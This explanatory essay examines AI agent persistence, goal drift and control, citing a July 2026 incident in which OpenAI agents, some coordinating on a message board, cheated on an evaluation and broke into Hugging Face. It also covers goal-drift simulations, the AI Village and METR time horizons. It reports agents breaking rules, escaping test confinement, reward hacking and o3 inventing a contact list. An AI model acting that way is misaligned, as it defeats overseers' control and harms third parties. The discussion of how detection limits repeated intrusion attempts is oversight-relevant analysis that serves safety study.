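Impossible tasks make this worse, because an agent can score on them only by cheating. OpenAI examined this in its technical report on a July 2026 incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents, some of them using a shared message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up on any task, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

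### Codex's Persistent mode and what followed it

Companies now advertise persistence. In 2025, Ars Technica's reviewers complained that tasks in OpenAI's browser agent tended to stop after a few minutes. By July 2026, OpenAI was promising that ChatGPT Work could stay with a project for hours (Ars Technica, *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, 2026). It had already released shared agents for teams that run in the cloud and keep working while their users are away (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026).

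On August 27, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex, in which it would "continue working until put to sleep" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent*, 2026). The setting appeared in the menu where users choose how much computation a model may use on a request. Under the instructions in the code, the agent should keep working after it answers a request by creating follow-up tasks for itself, across sessions, based on past interactions and its knowledge of the user. It may message the user unprompted, but only sparingly. The mode gives it no new permissions, and it needs approval before changing anything outside the user's own system.

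The blog post *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) examines the same public code. Before each sleep, the agent has to record its goal, recent status, the criteria for finishing and the time of the next check. It wakes every one to three minutes while something is happening and less often when progress is slow. The post sorts background agents by who sets the alarm and who writes the task list. A person does both for an ordinary scheduled job, whereas in Persistent mode the model would do both, within written limits.

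Models may lack the judgement this requires. The post cites ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model correctly decided whether to step in and help only 64.4% of the time. It also describes ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that OpenAI retired in June 2026 after nine months, partly because it kept returning to matters users had settled weeks before. To be useful, an agent has to drop finished goals as well as remember open ones.

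OpenAI confirmed the test to Wired but had no immediate plans to release the mode. According to 凤凰网's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wired report, OpenAI's head of core products, Thibault Sottiaux, likened the company's open-source code to a shared playground for trying things out. In early September, the mode was still disabled on OpenAI's servers.

On September 29, the company launched a different product, *dots*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes dots as agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, keeps working after the user leaves, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) likens dots to OpenClaw. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever released Persistent mode or whether dots developed from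 it.

### Is it the model or the harness that persists?

A sceptic can reply that all this persistence comes from the harness rather than the model. A timer will wake even a bad model, and a loop can keep a model working by restarting it whenever it stops. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes the /goal command as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", a script that gives an agent the same task repeatedly. The user sets a goal, and the harness starts another round until the agent reaches it.

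Someone who only wants Friday's summary has little reason to care whether persistence comes from the harness or the model's weights. The difference matters more for safety, because people can remove a harness's persistence by deleting the timer, while a habit trained into the weights stays with the model in every harness that uses it.

Researchers could separate the two by running several models in each of several harnesses and measuring, say, how often each pair resumes a task correctly after an interruption. The score for model $m$ in harness $h$ then breaks down as

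$Y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's contribution, $\beta_h$ is the harness's, and $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever depends on the particular pairing. Here is an invented example:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model, trained in harness A | 90% | 60% |
| Older model | 50% | 45% |

The newer model does better than the older one in both harnesses, so some of its persistence comes from its weights. But its score drops 30 points when it is moved from harness A to harness B, while the older model's drops 5. The additional 25-point drop is due to the newer model's pairing with harness A, and training a model to work from one harness's summaries might well produce such a gap.

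Existing evidence covers only parts of such a table. The harness swaps that Gertler and colleagues collected changed how many tasks a model solved, which is not quite the same as how long it kept trying. After the July incident, OpenAI ran the models with the harness and system prompt of its public ChatGPT service, and their propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, even though their weights were unchanged. However, the harness and the prompt changed together, and the models may have tried just as long by permitted means. OpenAI's comparison of its long-running model with earlier ones suggests that the weights affect persistence, but its account does not establish that all of them ran in the same harness.

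Outsiders can now run a better test, because OpenAI has open-sourced the harness behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports. They could run other companies' models in it with the same token budget, number of wake-ups and wording of the goal. A simpler test would remove the timer and the notes, give each model a single run with an obstacle, and count how many times it tries before it stops. With everything else equal, any difference between the models would have to come from their weights.

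## The view that reliability, access and human defences set the limits

On a third view, even if such tests found that some models persist in every harness, we would still know little about how much harm those models could do, because persistence is only one ability among many. The harm depends mostly on what an agent has access to, how reliably it works, and how well people have protected the things it could damage.

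The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known holders of this view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. The essay is not about persistence, so applying it to that question takes a few extra steps of reasoning.

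### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system is able to do. They describe loss of control as a two-step process in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they want to stop capability from turning into power. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing that first step and try to align the systems' goals with human interests instead.

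The forum agent's power is roughly limited to actions that it can carry out competently and that its accounts, permissions and surroundings leave open to it. If the agent can only post comments, a much better model could do more things competently, but the worst it could do in this role is post harmful comments. If the team member also lets it edit the project's files, even the old model could delete them on Monday morning, before it has had to remember anything.

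Many of the controls in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay work by limiting $A$. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and reversible actions let people undo mistakes. Audits and monitoring catch some of the remaining problems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers tend to start approving actions without checking them, and a company whose reviewers do check loses out to a less careful competitor.

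Hacking makes it harder to separate capability from power. An agent that can find a weakness in its sandbox can use a permitted action to gain access to forbidden ones, so a larger $C$ produces a larger $A$. After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, named cyberoffence as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. This feedback is probably part of the reason they consider it urgent.

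### Average and dependable performance

The 2025 essay also describes a "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle wherever errors do serious damage.

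An average score can hide this gap. Two agents might each process 90% of a company's invoices correctly. One always succeeds with nine kinds of invoice out of ten and always fails with the tenth. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice. Given five invoices of the same kind, the first agent gets all five right for 90% of kinds, while the second does so only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. The company can have a person handle the kind of invoice the first agent fails on, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy for this sort of reason.

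People who hold this view expect unreliable agents to fail before anyone trusts them with important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less critical work.

Attackers don't apply this filter. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time is useless for paying invoices, but an attacker who points it at 1,000 companies will break into about ten. Attackers also don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that their argument about slow adoption applies to the labour market, whereas misuse depends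 on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

### Harm without a lasting purpose in the machine

An attacker can also supply the purpose. In an example from the 2025 essay, someone uses AI to target an employee of a large company with a fraudulent email. The steps include scanning social media profiles, picking a target, writing a persuasive message and using the stolen password. Most of these steps look innocent on their own. The attacker's "orchestration code", which is effectively a harness, contains the plan that connects them. The model that writes the email isn't given enough context to show whether it is for marketing or fraud, and it needs no memory of the previous step. The fraud would still work even if the model had all four of the defects that Perrier and Bennett describe.

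A person directs such an attack, so it is not autonomous harm in the strict sense and does not refute the premise that undirected harm requires a lasting purpose. Accidents are a better counterexample. If the forum agent misreads a comment and runs a command that erases the project's archive, it causes damage that nobody directed, with one action in one run. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much larger accident, in which a single agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehaviour destroys data on a vast scale. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

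Many cases fall in between. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to find out how their test was graded. People had given them the aim of doing well on the test, but not the plan to attack another company. An agent can do damage even if its goal comes from a user and lasts only a short time. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. That is a fair warning about language, but the agents still chose a harmful method that nobody had asked for.

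### Defenders and repeated attempts

Narayanan and Kapoor put much of their hope in defenders, and cite *fuzzers*, programs that search for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The reply to Thompson admits that earlier transitions were painful, that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Restricting the best models would gain only months, because freely downloadable ones are not far behind, so Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use that time to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

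A simple model shows how defences could make persistence less useful. Suppose each attempt to break into a system succeeds with probability $q$, gets the attacker detected and locked out with probability $d$, and otherwise changes nothing. The probability of a break-in within $k$ attempts is

$P(k) = \dfrac{q}{q+d}\left[1-(1-q-d)^k\right]$

With $q = 1\%$, this gives:

| | 20 attempts | 500 attempts |
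|---|---|---|
| No detection ($d = 0$) | 18% | 99% |
| Detection ($d = 9\%$) | 9% | 10% |

An agent that keeps trying is almost certain to break in eventually if its attempts go undetected. Detection caps the probability at $q/(q+d)$, or 10%, however many times the agent tries. If real defences work like this, improving them would do more for safety than limiting agents' memory.

### Agents that act quickly, together or unwatched

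The reassuring row of the table assumes that the lockout is immediate, that it stops the whole attack, and that a person or program is watching. The agent's speed undermines the first assumption. If staff need an hour to respond to an alert and the agent makes one attempt a minute, it gets 60 more attempts after detection, with a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed is irrelevant to most real-world tasks. For exceptions such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they pointed out that people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. An automatic lockout would be such a tool, so their answer is reasonable if companies install one.

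Many agents are harder to stop than one. If each lockout stops only one agent, and 20 agents each have an independent 10% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The 2025 essay mentions an agent that escapes and copies itself, but most of its examples involve a single system. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together on a message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation of such swarms "relatively mundane". He may be right, but a mundane mechanism is enough to raise the chance of a break-in from 10% to 88%. Kapoor and Narayanan now discuss swarms directly. They think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the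 advantage, and they want urgent action even though the evidence is not conclusive.

The events of the summer most weakened the assumption that agents are supervised. Jackson and Ford recount that OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing, the earliest in late May. If nobody acts on the warnings, $d$ is effectively zero and persistence is an advantage again. The 2025 essay had also expected AI's risks to arise mainly in deployment and had relied on early tests to expose badly behaved systems, but in July the damage happened during a test. It also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. This now looks doubtful, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded behaviour similar to the July agents'.

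Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed *jaggedness*, the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They still favour controlling agents over relying on alignment, and argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In 2025 they expected better control to come mainly from market forces, but they no longer expect it to come mostly on its own. They now want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, along with more research on control, practical tools, and standards for how AI companies are run.

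They also claim that the incidents give some support to their *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that dangerous behaviour should show up in minor forms before it becomes catastrophic, giving society time to react. The July agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) likewise reports that the immediate consequences were limited, though similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The incidents fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because agents that hid their tracks well would not have been caught.

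AI's effects may also stop being gradual. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that they may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless something like *recursive self-improvement*, AI automating the research that improves AI, causes a discontinuity. Patel now thinks that could happen soon. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that agents produced. Such results go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

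### Where the three views disagree

The first two views differ on four questions: whether an agent keeps its goal once other text fills its context; whether its notes preserve the details and prohibitions that later runs need or only a plausible summary; whether it can act at the right time, with or without a clock; and whether it can sustain an exchange with others instead of just reacting to the latest message. Narayanan and Kapoor's view could be right under almost any answers to these, because it depends more on a fifth question, how much persistence a given harm requires. If one action or a few minutes' work is enough, even a forgetful agent is dangerous when it has the wrong access, but if the harm takes weeks of concealed effort, the other four questions matter a great deal.

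## Whether agents keep to an assigned goal

The most careful tests of whether agents keep to a goal are simulations in which each action serves either the assigned goal or a rival one. The better models in these tests keep to the assigned goal for longer than Perrier and Bennett's list of defects might suggest. But some agents drift even when the goal is still written in full at the top of their context, so lost information can't be the only cause.

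### A trading simulation with rival goals

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a language model manage a fictional investment fund. The *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks. Some stocks suited the goal of low emissions and others suited the goal of profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

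In one version, the agent received messages for 30 steps that pushed it toward the rival goal without directly telling it to change its goal. An agent told to cut emissions might read that its competitors were earning more, or receive emails from unhappy stakeholders. It also received distracting technical questions and, once it began to drift, news articles praising its new strategy.

Another version tested whether an agent could put a goal aside and come back to it. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the agent had to check the fund's size itself to know when the phase was over. In the hardest version, the agent also received messages in favour of profit once it should have switched back. These runs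 could exceed 100,000 tokens.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no profit phase. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of its available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline, and $\phi_e$ the same share in the test. Similarly, let $\psi_b$ and $\psi_e$ be the shares of the final portfolio held in stocks that suit the rival goal. Then

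$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2 for drift through actions. The inaction score, used only when the agent has to switch goals, measures its failure to sell what it bought during the profit phase. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over 20 random seeds. Negative differences are set to zero before averaging, so an agent whose choices merely vary from run to run would still get a small positive score.

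| Model | Pressure to abandon profit, goal stated once | Return to cutting emissions, goal stated emphatically |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through actions in 240 runs, and slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift, growing with the length of the profit phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost no drift through actions but growing drift through inaction |
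| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 steps, even without pressure |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one column and the best in the other, and the wording of the goal probably explains much of this. When the system prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, drift under pressure almost disappeared. A human manager hired to raise profits would also pay attention if the fund's stakeholders kept asking for lower emissions, so the high drift scores may partly reflect agents trying to work out whose wishes counted. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness or honesty caused more drift than blunt demands.

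This explanation doesn't account for the goal-switching results, because those runs always used the emphatic wording and three of the four models still drifted substantially. The harness also kept the original instruction in context throughout, so compaction had not removed it.

### Copying what came before

One possible cause of drift is the amount of text between the instruction and the decision. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case. This counts against the idea that instructions lose influence merely because text accumulates, although a block of identical tokens may be easier to ignore than 90,000 tokens of market news.

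They favour the explanation that agents copy patterns from their own context. If the transcript contains 32 quarters in which the manager buys oil stocks, the agent is likely to continue by buying more. To test this, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings and left the incoming messages unchanged. Drift rose with the number of random replies, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the original experiment.

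Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The test is also indirect, because an agent that copies gibberish can't operate its trading tools and automatically gets the maximum score. The score may therefore reflect how easily a model is disrupted more than how readily it adopts a different goal.

In another test, models continued each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks when continuing its own work, but it began to do so when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Again, most of the individual differences were not significant.

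Across the experiments, agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. If an agent makes only correct new trades but keeps its old stocks, most of the fund's money can stay invested for the old goal. A person who reviewed only the latest trades would think the agent had returned to its assigned goal.

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end what its goal was. The answers largely matched the agents' behaviour. GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal in most runs of the hardest version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These older models therefore showed little of the gap that Perrier and Bennett describe between reciting a goal and acting on it, though some newer models do show it.

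### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with seven newer models or variants, and with GPT-4o mini for comparison. They changed the score so that an agent could recover. At step $t$, with $B_{\text{goal}}$ invested in line with the goal, $B_{\text{rival}}$ invested against it and a total budget of $B$,

$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\dfrac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B}\right)$

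An agent that invests everything correctly scores 0, one that splits its money evenly scores 0.5, and one that invests everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. The older score accumulated over the whole run, so an early mistake stayed in it permanently.

When models were assigned the goal of profit and pressured for 30 steps to cut emissions, only GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal. Every newer model showed zero drift apart from minor fluctuations. All the models in the 2025 study had drifted, so on this test the problem nearly vanished within a year, though Menon and colleagues worded the goal even more emphatically than in the 2025 study.

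In the next test, GPT-4o mini played the first 30 steps and drifted from its assigned goal. A newer model then received the transcript and played 10 more. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted direct pressure, continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out intermediate thoughts before acting, usually identified the assigned goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

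The goal-switching version was even harder. GPT-4o mini made the decisions in both the temporary phase and the first 10 steps after it. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within 10 steps after a 16-step temporary phase, but only GPT-5.1 did so after a 32-step one. Most of the others could name the right goal and spent each new quarter's budget on it, but they kept the stocks GPT-4o mini left them.

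Some failures to keep to a goal may come from confusion about what it required. GPT-5-mini followed the goal imperfectly when the prompt did not mention that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio, but recovered completely when the prompt made this clear. For most other models, the clearer prompt made little difference.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models drift because they give the system prompt too little weight. They put one goal in the system prompt and an opposing one in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it inherited drift easily. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several tests. How closely a model follows the system prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists drift.

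In a further test, the experimenters changed the goal in each agent's system prompt after 15 steps without telling it, then had it continue from its own transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched too. An agent can therefore appear to keep to its assigned goal when it is only continuing its past behaviour.

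Inherited drift seems to depend on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ordered the queue in an emergency room. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in one or both of the takeover tests. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. "Drift" here means ignoring an instruction that many people would want an agent to refuse, so a low score shows obedience rather than good judgement. Menon and colleagues also note that models that drift less may be harder to correct and more dangerous if their goals are bad.

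These results suggest that the agent following the forum thread may not simply resume its task from its notes when a newer model replaces the old one on Wednesday. If the old model has spent two days arguing about the file format instead of answering questions, the new model may keep arguing when given the full transcript, even though it is a better model. A short note with the original request might work better than the full transcript.

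### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

The trading agents chose between two goals, with a clear right answer each quarter. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents much vaguer assignments, such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they share a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the organisers assigned 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each to a changing cast of 19 models, according to Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

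OpenAI's o3 regularly worked on spreadsheets instead of its assignments. It also invented a contact list of 93 people for an event, and the other agents believed it and wasted more than eight hours on the list. GPT-5 also worked on spreadsheets instead of its goals, sometimes for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that faulty software had trapped it, when it was clicking in the wrong places.

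A subtask often replaced the goal. AI Digest's timeline of the project includes summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may contain errors. According to one summary, agents assigned to hold debates stopped to document supposed software bugs, although an organiser repeatedly told them to return to debating. Nearly half of the bugs could not be reproduced. According to another, agents assigned to make a daily puzzle game popular spent most of 11 days on deployment and login problems. Fixing these problems was a reasonable step toward a popular game, much as making a profit was a permitted step toward lower emissions in the trading simulation. In both cases, the agents had trouble moving on from that step to the goal.

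The late-2025 models did much better. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's failures, though OpenAI released it only in December, so it had had much less time than o3 to show them. Tekofsky also reports that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 15 chess matches to Sonnet's 8 in one tournament. Even the better agents often became less effective once they had finished the most obvious tasks.

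Tekofsky calls these events "existence proofs", meaning they show what agents can do but not how often. The Village has one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its notes with reports of software errors, and a fresh copy might not have blamed the software for its next misclick. Weaker agents also distracted stronger ones, some of which might have done better alone.

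The project has since grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich (2026) in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In spring 2026, the organisers repeated the charity goal with newer models. The agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to fewer people watching and to people no longer being able to join the agents' chat. The agents' work was more impressive than in 2025 and included several websites and a promotional video.

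How the agents spent their time is better evidence of whether they kept to the goal than the money they raised. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. Claude Opus joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments there. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new work. Some 2026 agents also replaced the assigned goal with a related one. In January, the goal was to elect a leader, but the GPT agents ran the election's infrastructure instead.

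### Keeping a shop

Running a business is a useful test because the goal stays the same for months and success can be measured in money. Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy on its own, but a run lasts more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed badly, for example because it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them.

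Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept its goal almost perfectly in the trading simulation. A Vending-Bench run is about 200 times as long and gives an agent many more ways to go wrong than buying the wrong kind of stock. The result also shows that average profit is a poor measure of goal keeping, because an agent can do well on average and still occasionally abandon its business.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop selling real goods in the company's office, and its first attempt lost money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveys such trials and reports that the second phase fixed the earlier failures and made a weekly profit. People could still manipulate the agent into giving away stock. This manipulation resembles the stakeholder emails in the trading simulation, except that customers could make direct requests. An agent trained to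 be helpful may fail to charge a customer who has a persuasive story. Anthropic's staff monitored the shop, so the profit does not show what the agent would have done if left alone for weeks.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then has an agent attempt every task several times and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

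The best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27 hours measure how difficult a task is for a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects many people's reading that an agent can work alone for that long, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task. By the same logic, the forum agent's 208 checks would mostly count as a task of a few minutes, even though the assignment lasts all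 week and the agent could lose track of it at any point.

The horizon still provides some evidence about goals. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that kept losing track of its goal couldn't finish such a task. High scores are therefore hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that models can't keep to a goal, at least within one self-contained assignment. Low scores are less informative, because an agent may remember its goal but lack the skill to achieve it.

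The figures are also rough. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The older set of tasks had few long ones, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

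Differences between kinds of work are larger still. METR (2026) noted that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models interpret images poorly. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at 80% success, the estimates are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons in the companies' data. He infers the METR horizons from models' general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a large gap is plausible because real projects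 are messy.

### From 27 hours to a month of work

A half-and-half chance at 27 hours does not by itself tell us how an agent would do on a task that takes a person a month. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to extrapolate. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task, however much it has already done. This is a *constant hazard*, like the decay of a radioactive atom, and the time horizon $h$ is the half-life. The chance of completing a task of length $T$ is then

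$S(T) = 2^{-T/h}$

With $h = 27$ hours, the agent has about a 2.5% risk of failure for each hour the task would take a human. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 36% of the time at 40 hours (a working week), and only 1.6% of the time at 160 hours (roughly a working month). If this is right, an agent that usually completes a day's work will almost never finish a month-long project without help.

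The model breaks down if agents can recover from errors. An agent that tests its code can find a mistake from an hour ago and undo it, so a longer task gives it more chances to go wrong but also more chances to put things right. Errors that compound break the model in the other direction. Once o3 had invented its contact list, every later hour of planning was more likely to fail. A more general formula covers both cases:

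$S(T) = 2^{-(T/h)^k}$

This is Ord's model when $k = 1$. The risk per hour falls as tasks get longer if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1.

Data on GPT-5 suggest a falling risk. It had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's results. A constant hazard predicts 44 minutes for the second figure, so GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than it should have. The same was true of o3, with 92 minutes and 20. GPT-5's two figures imply a $k$ of about 0.67. Here is what that would mean for a model with a 27-hour horizon:

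| Length of task for a person | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | Falling hazard ($k = 0.67$) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 hours | 80% | 72% |
| 40 hours | 36% | 41% |
| 160 hours | 1.6% | 10% |

The difference is small for a week's work, but for a month's work the falling hazard gives about six times the chance of success. This is only an illustration, because two points determine such a curve completely and newer models may have a different $k$. However, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which suggests that the gap between them has not closed much.

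METR's data suggest that the hazard falls because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, rather than because agents are good at recovering. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures struck at random at a constant rate, an agent given six attempts per task, METR's usual number, would succeed every time on fewer than 7% of these tasks. So GPT-5's failures depended mostly on which task it got. It probably lacked some skill that the failed tasks required, in which case working more steadily would not have helped.

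Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard even if agents never recover from anything. If a model always completes half of all tasks and always fails the other half, regardless of length, its success rate is 50% for both an hour's work and a month's. Ord's formula may therefore seriously understate what an agent could do in a month, whether useful or harmful, if the work were familiar and included nothing the agent was unable to do. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with no emails or old notes to mislead the agent. Over weeks of real-world work, misleading information might raise the hazard again.

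### An experiment that would settle it

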